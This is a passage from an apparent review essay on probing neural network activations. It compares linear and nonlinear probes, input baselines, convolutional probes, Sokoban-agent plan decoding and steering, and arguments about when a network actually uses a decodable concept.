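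The test can't support his further claim that no decoder could recover colour. If listing every colour already earns almost full marks, a probe that read each object's colour could hardly score higher. The test set was also tiny. It held a fifth of the 85 objects, or 17, so 88% means 15 objects.

Three of the five pairs on which every decoder failed are colour tasks, and a fourth is synonyms. Most words have their own synonym, so the right answer for a held-out word will seldom be among the probe's training labels. Plurals probably have the same problem. The probe scored 0% on them in the base version of Gemma, while the untrained logit lens reached 80%. Of the five failures, only the remaining one, on first letters in the base version of Llama, is very informative. Accuracy there was 33%, against 31% with shuffled labels.

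The positive results also leave open how much the probe computed itself. Nadaf tested the probes on words they had not seen in training, so the shuffled copy could not benefit from memorised labels, and its score mostly reflects guessing common answers. Ten guesses at one of 26 letters give about 38% if all letters are equally common, close to the 35% above. A probe that beats this score is doing more than guessing, but it may still have computed the first letter from the identity of the word. It may have done the same for capitals in the base version of Llama, which it read best at layer 2 of 32, when the model has done little processing. Running the same probe on the plain word embeddings would help test this.

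The steering results are less paradoxical than the title suggests. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so the lens failing at every layer implies that the unsteered model did not have the expected first token among its ten most likely. The added vector got the model to do a task it was not already doing. Nadaf argues that these vectors work as instructions rather than answers, and he has decent evidence, because they work best in early layers and passing them through the output step gives meaningless tokens even when steering succeeds over 90% of the time. Part of the gap between steering and the lens may come from scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, usually up to five tokens, while the lens counted as successful only if the answer's first token appeared immediately.

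### A bag of words does as well

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, compared probes of a model's activations with a baseline that uses the input text. They studied the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tested whether its summary activation for a caption encodes spatial relations. They built captions from labelled scenes and changed one relation in each, for example from "on" to "beneath". They trained the probes on about 1,200 original captions to identify which of 16 relations each one described, then tested them on edited captions from other images. The score is the share of edited captions for which the probe gives the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected from guessing, so its maximum is 0.938. The input baseline is a *bag of words*, which lists how often each word occurs but ignores word order.

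| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Probe with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 |

Adding hidden layers to the probe raises the score almost fivefold at layer 2, but the gain is gone by layer 10. The gain at layer 2 does not show that CLIP's early layers encode spatial relations nonlinearly, because the same probe gets 0.218 from word counts alone (bottom row). After two layers, the summary activation may be little more than a blend of the caption's words, which would be enough to explain the gain.

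The bottom row also shows that a bigger probe is not always a stronger one, since the linear probe reads word counts much better. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar case in small models trained on formal tasks, where a linear probe scored only 56.0% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 52.5%. Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best-performing probe, which need not be the most flexible.

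Garg and Shani also built a test on which the input baseline, a bag of words, can only guess. They swapped the subject and object of captions ("cat on mat" becomes "mat on cat"), which leaves the word counts unchanged. A probe on CLIP's last layer distinguished original captions from swapped ones with 57.4% accuracy. CLIP therefore keeps a little information about word order, or about which arrangement is more plausible, since the original captions usually describe the likelier scene.

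The result for colour differed from the one for spatial relations. When the edit changed an object's colour, the probe with two hidden layers scored 0.319 on CLIP's last layer and 0.259 on the bag of words. By this comparison, CLIP makes colour easier for that probe to read than word counts do. This doesn't show that CLIP uses the information to match captions with images, and several researchers, including Ravichander and Elazar in separate 2021 papers, have raised this objection to probing in general. Suppose the network that tells cats from dogs had also learned to report indoor scenes, and someone then deleted that output. A probe for "indoors" may well do far better on the last shared layer than on shuffled labels, on the raw pixels or on an untrained copy, even if the remaining output ignores the concept.

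## What have convolutional probes found, and was it used?

A probe can read many concepts like "indoors" from real image networks, although the output may not depend on them. The layers of these networks hold feature maps, so researchers often read them with convolutional probes. Such a probe may succeed where a linear probe on one location fails. As the example of neighbouring walls showed, this may be due to its wider window, its hidden layer or both, and only a gain from the hidden layer is evidence about whether the network's code is nonlinear.

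### Window and hidden layer

Let $h(x,y)$ be the activation at one location of a feature map. A convolutional probe with a single layer of 3×3 filters gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$s_k(x,y) = \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} \langle w_k^{ij},\, h(x+i,\,y+j)\rangle + b_k$$

and predicts the answer with the highest score. The score is the sum of nine linear readings, one for each location in the window, plus a constant. The probe uses the same nine weight vectors at every location, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the map. A 1×1 probe keeps only the middle term, which makes it an ordinary linear probe applied to each location separately.

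A deeper probe computes several such sums, applies a nonlinear function to them (usually one that replaces negative values with 0) and runs another convolution over the result. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover a window of 5×5 locations, and three cover 7×7. Adding layers therefore widens the window as well as making the probe nonlinear, so a better score could come from either change.

Suppose that each square of a board has an activation with three entries: a 1 or 0 for whether the square is a wall, and two unrelated signs $a$ and $b$. Four probes then differ in what they can read without error:

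| Concept | 1×1, linear | 1×1, hidden layer | 3×3, linear | 3×3, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This square is a wall | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The product $ab$ at this square | no | yes | no | yes |
| At least one neighbour is a wall | no | no | yes | yes |
| Exactly one neighbour is a wall | no | no | no | yes |

Comparing the last two columns tests for a nonlinear code, since their probes have the same window. The deeper probe can keep to that window by using 3×3 filters in its first layer and 1×1 filters afterwards.

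The window size a probe needs is also evidence of what the network has computed. If an earlier layer has already counted the neighbouring walls and stored the count at each square, a 1×1 linear probe can read "at least one neighbour is a wall". If only a wider probe succeeds, the probe itself may be combining information from neighbouring squares.

At the edge of the map, a 3×3 window extends past the border, so a probe usually adds a frame of zeros around the map, called *zero-padding*. The probe can then detect the edge from these added zeros rather than from the map itself, which complicates the results for any concept related to position.

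### Position in the image

A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so its output would seem to depend on what is in its window and not on where the window is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this on VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to classify photographs. They froze the networks, resized feature maps from five depths to a common size, and trained a single unpadded 3×3 layer on these maps to output a gradient rising steadily from left to right, the same for every image. They scored the probe by the rank correlation between its output and this gradient.

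On natural photographs, the probe scored 0.012 from raw pixels, 0.742 from VGG and 0.933 from ResNet. ResNet's score was higher on plain black images, at 0.987, so the probe was not relying on the pictures' content. An unpadded probe of raw pixels must fail on a black image because it gives the same output everywhere. The baseline therefore shows that the network supplies the position signal, but not that training produced it. None of the main comparisons uses an untrained network, and padding could give such a network a position signal too.

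Islam and colleagues think the signal comes from padding. Filters at the border of a padded map respond to the zeros, and each further layer spreads the effect further inwards. Consistent with this, the score rises from 0.101 for a probe on VGG's first block to 0.657 for a probe on its last. When they removed the padding from VGG without retraining it, the score for all five blocks together fell from 0.742 to 0.381. It is unclear what produces the rest of the score. Padding the probe itself raised its score on raw pixels from 0.012 to 0.274, and padding it with a frame two zeros wide raised the score to 0.397, slightly above the 0.381 for an unpadded probe on VGG without padding.

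They also varied the probe and used two other targets, a bump in the middle of the image and a set of repeating stripes. The scores for VGG on natural photographs allow the comparison of window and depth:

| Probe | Window | Gradient | Bump | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1×1 layer | 1×1 | 0.542 | 0.724 | 0.317 |
| One 3×3 layer | 3×3 | 0.742 | 0.814 | 0.405 |
| Two 3×3 layers | 5×5 | 0.797 | 0.828 | 0.483 |
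| Three 3×3 layers | 7×7 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.491 |
| One 7×7 layer | 7×7 | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.487 |

Islam and colleagues suggest that stacking layers may help because it widens the window or because the code needs a nonlinear probe. The last two rows favour the wider window. A single linear layer with a 7×7 window does almost as well as three layers with the same window, and the largest gap is 0.019, for the bump. Even this gap is evidence of nonlinearity only if the stacked layers have a nonlinear function between them. The paper's conclusion mentions "non-linear readout", but its formula for the probe contains only convolutions, which are still linear when stacked.

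Position was therefore recoverable, mostly by linear means, and there is some indirect evidence that networks use it. Islam and colleagues trained new VGG networks with and without padding on two tasks where position should help: marking the most eye-catching region of a photograph, and labeling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Without padding, the score on the first task fell from 0.78 to 0.36 on one dataset, and the score on the second fell from 23.1% to 12.3%. But removing padding also shrinks the feature maps and changes how the network treats everything near the border, so the loss of position may explain only part of the drop.

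The follow-up comes closer to testing whether a network uses position. Most image classifiers end with *global pooling*, which averages each entry of the activation (each *channel*) over all locations and so seems to erase position. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small pictures on a grid and trained a network to report the grid cell from the pooled channels. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. When they trained a second network with its pooled channels shuffled at random before the final layer, accuracy with 49 cells was only 21.4%. Shuffling reduced object recognition much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%. Position can therefore survive pooling in the pattern of which channels are active. Accuracy was still 100% when the padding repeated or mirrored the edge of the map instead of adding zeros, so zeros are evidently not essential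 to a network trained for this task.

Islam and colleagues then identified position-coding channels in networks trained for ordinary purposes. They report that segmentation, the pixel-labelling task, relied on these channels significantly more than on randomly chosen ones. They could also damage the output in one region of the image by targeting the channels tied to it.

This is direct evidence that the network uses those channels, but weaker evidence that it uses position, because a channel may encode other information too. The regional attack was on street scenes, where the bottom of the image is usually road, so a channel for "bottom" could partly be a channel for "road". The attack also doesn't provide a way to steer position, because it only makes the output worse.

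### Rebuilding the image

Some researchers have trained decoders to recover the whole image from a layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Their decoder enlarges a small feature map step by step, with a convolution at each step. Training minimises the squared difference between the original image $x$ and the reconstruction, and the best possible decoder for that loss outputs

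$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[x \mid \phi = \phi_0\right],$$

the average of all natural images that give the activation $\phi_0$. If half of those images show a red car and half show the same car in blue, the decoder should paint it purple. A sharp detail in the reconstruction is one that the activation determines, at least for natural images, and blur marks what it leaves open. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), likewise attributes the blur to this averaging.

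Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions kept the colours and rough position of objects even when the decoder received only the predicted class probabilities. They had expected the late layers of a classifier to discard more of this information, since an object's class doesn't depend on where it is in the image. The reconstruction error did roughly double between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one.

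The decoder for AlexNet's last layer has about 40 million weights, nearly all of them in three fully connected layers before the convolutions, which gives it ample capacity to learn what photographs usually look like. Another of the researchers' experiments shows that their decoders did learn this. The researchers computed older, hand-designed image features from greyscale photographs, so the features held no colour, and trained decoders to produce the colour originals. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but sometimes left an area grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour.

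A decoder that recognises grass can colour it green without reading any colour from AlexNet, so a fairer test uses objects whose colour can't be guessed. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, and reconstructed each version from AlexNet's last layer. They present this as an illustration of how that layer preserves colour and how colour influences classification. The influence on classification hints that the network uses colour, but it comes from changing the pixels, which changes every layer. Without an edit to the activations, the inversion results show that colour and layout can be recovered, but not whether the network uses them.

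Modern decoders are far more powerful. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a network attached to a frozen diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps) to guide it with a classifier's last feature map. They tested this with ResNet50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, running each generated image back through the classifier. In 87% to 95% of cases, the classifier's top prediction for the original photograph was among its top five for the generated image.

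A baseline in the paper's appendix makes that figure less impressive. When the generator received only the name of the class and no feature map, the three classifiers had the right class among their top five for 89% to 93% of the images. For ResNet50, the class name did slightly better than the feature map (89% against 87%), although the two tests are not quite the same. The generator can produce a toucan from the name alone, so a recognisable toucan is weak evidence of what the feature map contained. A more informative measure is the cosine similarity between the original and regenerated feature maps, where 1 means the same direction. It was typically 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.57 for SwinV2. When the generator received only the average of the map over all locations, these values fell to between 0.09 and 0.18.

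The comparison with averaged maps is an unusually clear example of information that can be recovered but is not used. ResNet50 averages its last feature map over 7×7 locations and computes the class scores from that average, so shuffling the 49 locations would not change the output. The spatial arrangement in this map helps the decoder rebuild the scene, but it affects the classification only through whatever information about it remains in the channel averages. Earlier layers may well use the arrangement.

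Failure to decode information also doesn't reliably show that the network doesn't use it. When images were generated from only the averaged map, ResNet50's first choice was recovered within the top five only 47% of the time, even though ResNet50 makes that choice from the average alone.

Neukirch and colleagues also edited feature maps. They weakened one concept to a quarter of its strength, generated images from the original and edited maps with the same random noise, and marked where the images differed. For a bird class in ConvNeXt, the three concepts they found corresponded to the background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. These comparisons help to name a concept. But they only show changes in the generator's images, not how the classifier's answer would change, so they don't demonstrate that the classifier uses the concept or can be steered with it.

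The same gap exists for three-dimensional concepts. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani et al., 2024) trained dense convolutional probes on frozen image models to predict each pixel's depth and the direction its surface faces. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, did well, and CLIP did much worse. The probes combined several of the image model's layers and had hidden layers of their own, so these scores measure what can be recovered with substantial further computation in the probe.

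### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The evidence is much more complete for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It has three recurrent layers, each holding an 8×8 feature map with 32 numbers per square, and it updates them three times before each move.

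The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of labels on individual squares. One label, the *box direction*, is the direction in which the next box to leave the square will move, or "never" if no box will leave it again. The other, the *agent direction*, is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. The labels come from what happens later in the episode, so a successful probe predicts the agent's future behaviour.

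All of their main probes are linear. A 1×1 probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, 160 in total, and a 3×3 probe has nine times as many, 1,440. The baseline is a probe with the same window on the raw board, where seven numbers per square give its contents. "Never" is by far the most common answer, so they used the macro F1 score. This computes, for each answer, a balance between how many of its cases the probe finds and how often the probe is right when it gives that answer, then averages over the five answers. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each answer gives, in percent:

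| What the probe reads | Agent direction, 1×1 | Agent direction, 3×3 | Box direction, 1×1 | Box direction, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 22.6 | 46.2 | 25.4 | 52.3 |
| Layer 1 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Layer 2 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Layer 3 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 93.9 |

The wider window roughly doubles the score on the raw board but adds only 1 to 8 points on the agent's layers. Windows of 5×5 and 7×7 also added little there. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores each square's part of the plan at that square. That seems approximately right, though the gain of 7 or 8 points at layer 1 is not negligible. Some of the gain may come from the probe's own computation, since the same window helps so much on the raw board.

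The raw-board baseline is limited because its probe reads only one or nine squares, while each activation can reflect the whole board. But a weighted sum would be unlikely to solve Sokoban even if it covered every square. The probes' scores also rose during training, mostly early on, so the architecture alone can't explain them. And when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 additional updates, as one would expect if the agent were still forming its plan.

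Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead represents a plan as a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Linear probes that read the entire feature map, with 10,240 weights, predicted these moves only somewhat better than probes of the raw board did. They infer that the agent doesn't represent such a list linearly and count this hypothesis as refuted.

A nonlinear probe might still do well on this concept by starting at the agent's square and following the decoded directions for three steps. It would sometimes be wrong, because several planned paths may start from the same place, but it could often be right even if the agent never computed "the move in three steps' time". The concept would then need a nonlinear probe only because following the directions takes some computation, all of which the probe would do.

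### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A 1×1 probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and they simply added this vector to the activation at a square:

$$h'(x,y) = h(x,y) + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path and would normally take the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path. They also added the appropriate direction vector at the start of the long path until the agent stepped there. A second set of levels offered a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made each set of 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they used vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length.

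| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe (%) | Agent's path: random (%) | Box's route: trained probe (%) | Box's route: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors clearly do better, but the random ones succeed surprisingly often. The random vectors' results on the agent's path vary widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across five random probes. Presumably almost any disturbance along the short path can sometimes make the agent leave it. Edits also don't always work best at the layer where the probe is most accurate. The 1×1 probe for box direction is most accurate at layer 2, but edits to the box's route work better at layer 3.

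The more persuasive experiment made the agent play better, which an edit that merely confused it would be unlikely to do. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target immediately blocks the way to a second box. The agent fails all of these levels unless it gets extra time before its first move. Adding either the vector for stepping into the corridor (the agent vector) or the one for pushing the box out of the way (the box vector) enabled it to solve levels without the extra time. Success depended on the layer, and at layer 2 the agent vector worked very well while the box vector did no better than random vectors.

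Both concepts could be recovered from this agent's activations and used to steer it, and there is good evidence that the agent uses them. Linear probes can read both concepts from single squares, so a nonlinear probe was unnecessary in the convolutional study with the strongest evidence of use.

### A harder test of the same idea

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a parallel study on another agent of the same design. Its probes are also linear and read one square at a time, but they combine all three layers. Their F1 scores were 86.4% for box direction and 72.3% for agent direction. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

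Their edit adapts to what is already in the activation. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction, they look for the activation closest to $h$ whose score $\langle h', p\rangle$ is at least a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - \langle h, p\rangle)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p$$

If $p = (3,4)$, then $\lVert p\rVert^2 = 25$, so adding $p$ once, as Bush and colleagues did, always raises the score by 25. With $\alpha = 30$, that is exactly enough for a score that starts at 5, but a score of $-20$ would reach only 5, and a score of 35 would rise to 60 although it needed no change. The adaptive edit adds $p$ once in the first case, twice in the second and not at all in the third. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four answers to zero. They say they needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

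They tested it on 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels, editing only the current square of the box or agent, and counted how often the next move changed as intended. For box direction, the success rate was 49.3%. They suggest that many edits failed because the intended move would have ruined the level, so the network avoided it. They therefore also report a "best-case" rate of 82.5%, for which they try all three alternative directions and count a success if any of them works.

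The best-case figure barely supports their explanation. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time. If the typical box had one or two ruinous directions and at least one workable one, the best-case figure should be above 87%, but it is below. The 49.3% average better measures how steerable a single box move is, and it is still substantial for levels where most alternatives to the agent's own choice are bad.

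The results for agent direction are strikingly different from those of Bush and colleagues. Edits changed the agent's move as intended in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with three attempts, compared with success rates above 90% on the handmade levels. Several differences in method could account for this:

- Bush and colleagues edited the whole short path at every step. When they left out the "never" vectors and added only directions, success on the agent's path fell sharply, and much more than for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square, where one changed direction has to compete with an otherwise intact plan. They themselves suspect that contradictory information on other squares caused many of their failures.
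- The handmade levels always had a second route that led to a solution. A different step in a hard level often has no such route behind it.
- The concepts differ slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues label a square with the direction in which the agent leaves it, and Bush and colleagues with the direction in which it arrives. The latter also tried the leaving direction and found that 1×1 probes read it moderately less well.

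The two studies agree fairly well about boxes. For the agent's own path, much of the influence seems to come from the "never" marks. The direction recorded at a single square has little influence by itself, although a linear probe reads it reasonably well.

Even with the box edits, the network usually found and followed a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a worse one. It is unclear how the network finds these plans. Because the decoded arrows grow from both boxes and targets, Bush and colleagues infer that it does something like a search in both directions at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a signal that scores competing plans against each other but didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in that sense.

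## Can the rest of the network read a concept that a linear probe cannot?

An activation can affect behaviour only through the downstream layers, which suggests that a probe should be able to compute what those layers can compute, and no more. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) makes this a rule by requiring the probe to have exactly the form of the component that reads the activations. In terms of usable information, $\mathcal{V}$ is then the set of functions that this component could compute for some choice of weights.

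They tried the rule on attention. Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate two kinds of component. An *attention head* lets one token take in information from other tokens, and an *MLP*, a small network with a hidden layer, then works on each token's activation separately. A head decides how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ by computing a score from their activations $r_i$ and $r_j$:

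$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$$

$K$ and $Q$ are learned matrices, so the score is a sum of products, each multiplying a reading of one token by a reading of the other. Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe of this form to predict a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They estimate that the tree of an English sentence carries 31.2 bits on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer and far fewer from an untrained copy. It extracted only about 23 when $K$ and $Q$ were forced to be equal, so a probe weaker than the head would have understated what a head can read.

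Then they replaced the probe with BERT's own heads, using the weights from BERT's training. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree, though several heads may share the work. "The network can read this" can therefore mean either that a component of this shape could read the concept with suitable weights, or that the trained component does read it. A matched probe tests only the first, weaker claim, so its success sets an upper limit on what the trained component reads. Its failure is more informative if it had enough training data, which it may not when the network learned from billions of words and the probe from a few thousand labelled examples.

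The rule also does little to limit the probe in early layers if "the reader" means everything downstream. At the pixels, for example, the matched probe would be a complete image classifier. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", since a strong enough decoder can find objects in the retina's signals even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. It seems better to match the probe to the next component or two and repeat the test at each layer.

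### The argument that readers are linear

Some components of a transformer are linear. Once an attention head has computed its scores, it multiplies the other tokens' activations by a fixed matrix, the *value-output map*, and adds a weighted average of the results to the receiving token's activation. At the end of the network, the *output matrix* turns the last activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that these linear interfaces explain why linear probes work so well on networks that are otherwise nonlinear.

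Their theorem assumes that each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, that the value-output maps and the output matrix act linearly, and that the network uses the same parameters at every token position. A concept $f$ is *communicable* if at least two contexts share a value of it and some weighted sum of an interface's outputs gives that value:

$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

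Here $W$ is the interface's matrix, $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$, $\phi$ holds the weights, and $g$ assigns a number to each value of the concept. According to the theorem, the part of $h(c)$ that is relevant to $f$ then lies in a linear subspace that is the same in every context.

To prove this, let $w = W^\top \phi$, so that the left-hand side is $\langle w, h(c)\rangle$. Two contexts with the same value of $f$ must give the same $\langle w, h(c)\rangle$, so their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$. The part of the activation that affects the left-hand side lies along $w$, which doesn't depend on the context.

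The theorem therefore establishes rather little. The vector $w$ is a linear probe, and the definition of "communicable" already assumes that it works, so the theorem shows only that a linear probe can read whatever a linear interface can read. The proof doesn't show that a network has to make its concepts communicable, and Saurez and colleagues accept that the theorem may not cover concepts used in attention scores.

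A linear interface can also carry a concept that it can't read. If a head copies the activation $(a, b)$ from one token to another, an MLP at the receiving token can compute $ab$ from the copy. The argument for linearity is stronger when the head averages over tokens. The activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ average to $(0,0)$, and so do $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so no probe can recover from the average whether both products were $+1$ or both were $-1$. If $ab$ had its own entry in the activation, averaging would preserve it. Training should therefore favour computing such a concept before pooling it, although a network doesn't have to do so.

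Saurez and colleagues tested whether the activation for a word such as "France" points the same way as the activations for phrases that imply it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, aligned the word more closely with its own phrases than with those of other classes. An untrained classifier that used only these word directions reached 84.2% accuracy on six classes of animal and 52.4% on six emotions, in the best head for each task. In GPT-2 Small the same method scored 25.4% and 17.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. GPT-2 has the same linear interfaces, so the architecture alone evidently doesn't produce these directions.

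In their most interesting experiment, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 (where 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which leaves remainder 1), with an MLP in place of the usual linear output matrix. The MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. With some random seeds the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in exactly those runs the linear probe succeeded too. The network uses the quotient, since it outputs it, so a linear probe can largely fail on a concept the network uses if the component that reads it is nonlinear. I think this is better evidence for matching the probe to that component than for the theorem, because if the network had kept its output matrix, that matrix would itself have been a successful linear probe.

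Earlier theorems on linearity have the same limit. Lee and colleagues point out that these theorems cover only the last layer, just before the output matrix. Lee and Kondor also start from the last layer when they argue for polynomial probes. They prove that if two models with linear output matrices give identical scores, an invertible linear map relates their final activations. No comparable result holds for earlier layers, whose activations still pass through MLPs.

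### What two hidden units can read

The hidden units of a simple MLP apply the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to a weighted sum. Two of them are enough for the product, as in the smallest probe that reads it:

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 0 | $+1$ |
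| $+1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 0 | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0 | 0 | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 2 | $+1$ |

No linear probe can read $ab$ from the activation that enters this MLP. But the MLP can write the product into an unused entry, turning $(a, b, 0)$ into $(a, b, ab)$. A linear probe can then read $ab$, a later attention head can average it over tokens, and the output matrix can read it.

A probe with one hidden layer has the same form as an MLP, so it isn't too strong for an activation that an MLP still has to process, as long as the probe has no more hidden units than that MLP. Attention heads can also compute products. If $K$ reads $a$ and $Q$ reads $b$, a token's attention score for itself is $ab$. A single head can therefore compute the degree-2 probe that Lee and Kondor used for agreement between tokens, which is a product of two linear readings.

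### Does a used concept become linear later?

If a network uses $ab$, some layer has to compute it, and later layers can read it most easily if it has its own direction. So if a network uses a concept that only a nonlinear probe can read at one layer, that concept should usually become linearly readable at a later layer, before the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how training a network against a probe for a concept can move the concept into a nonlinear code that the network still uses. If the prediction holds, a linear probe at some later layer should find the concept again.

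For spatial relations in CLIP's captions, Garg and Shani found that the nonlinear probe's advantage in early layers disappeared without any matching rise in the linear probe's score. They also probed the word that names the relation, and concluded that the relation is lost on the way to the caption's summary activation rather than encoded there nonlinearly. CLIP compares a caption with an image by projecting the last summary activation linearly and measuring its angle to the image's vector, so a relation that affected the match in its own right should be linearly readable there. The linear probe's failure to improve is therefore decent evidence that CLIP does not use the relation to match captions with images.

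The prediction has exceptions, because a network may use the parts of a concept without ever forming the whole. The Sokoban agent's "move in three steps' time" may be such a concept, though editing the plan would still change that move. Distinguishing an effect of $ab$ from an effect of its parts requires interventions, since the probe's score is the same in both cases.

A network can also fold the concept into its output. Suppose it has to output 1 when $a = b$ and a further sign $d$ is $+1$, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units do this in one step:

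$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+d-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b+d-2)$$

The product $ab$ decides the output whenever $d = +1$, but the network never computes it separately. When $d = -1$, both units are 0 and add no information beyond $a$ and $b$. A linear probe for $ab$ that reads $a$, $b$, $d$ and both units therefore gets at most seven of the eight cases right, compared with six before the layer. A researcher with real, noisy data could easily mistake this result for a linear code with some errors. The layer does make the concept "$a = b$ and $d = +1$" linearly readable.

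Sometimes a concept becomes linear somewhere other than where the probe was applied. In the modular-division network, the quotient should be linearly readable from the hidden units of the final MLP, because the only computation after them is a weighted sum. A linear probe on the activations that enter this MLP misses it. If an attention head computes $ab$ as an attention score, the product may exist only as a number that controls how strongly the head copies other information.

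In Nadaf, the nonlinear probe read first letters from the instruction-tuned Gemma at layer 38, close to the output, where both lenses failed. The concept may stay nonlinear almost to the end, but a linear probe that learned its own directions might have done as well as the nonlinear one, because the lenses are tied to the directions of the output matrix. The unsteered model also wasn't producing those letters, so it wasn't using the concept in a way the prediction covers.

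A concept being linearly readable at a later layer is only weak evidence that the network uses it, because nonlinear layers often make concepts linearly readable by accident. The fifty random units from the earlier example make $ab$ linearly readable even though nothing uses it. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, the linearly readable XOR was also a by-product, since the network's task was to compute the "and" of pairs of inputs. The prediction is therefore more useful for ruling out that a network uses a concept than for showing that it does.

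### Position in a grid walker

"Later" can't simply mean "at the last layer". Lee and colleagues describe work on language models in which the linear readability of sentiment and the effect of steering it both peaked in the middle layers and then declined. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows how such a decline can happen in transformers with one or two layers.

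A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps to reach a set endpoint. All paths that end there are equally likely. The models see up to eight moves and predict the next one. In some versions the walker must return to the centre, with or without obstacles, and in another it ends at either of two points. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position and how many steps it has taken.

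The first attention head computes position by giving each kind of move a vector and averaging the vectors over the moves so far. For example, the moves right, right, up average to $(2/3, 1/3)$, which is the position divided by the number of steps. Because averaging is linear, a linear probe can read position in this form immediately after attention.

The next move depends on other quantities, which the researchers call the effective field. For a walker that returns to the centre without obstacles, one component is $\operatorname{artanh}\big((x+y)/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps left. No weighted sum of position and time gives this exactly, and linear probes did not read the field cleanly before the MLP. Near the output they read it almost perfectly, which was nearly guaranteed because the field is a fixed linear function of the model's output scores. The field therefore behaves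 as predicted for a concept that the network uses.

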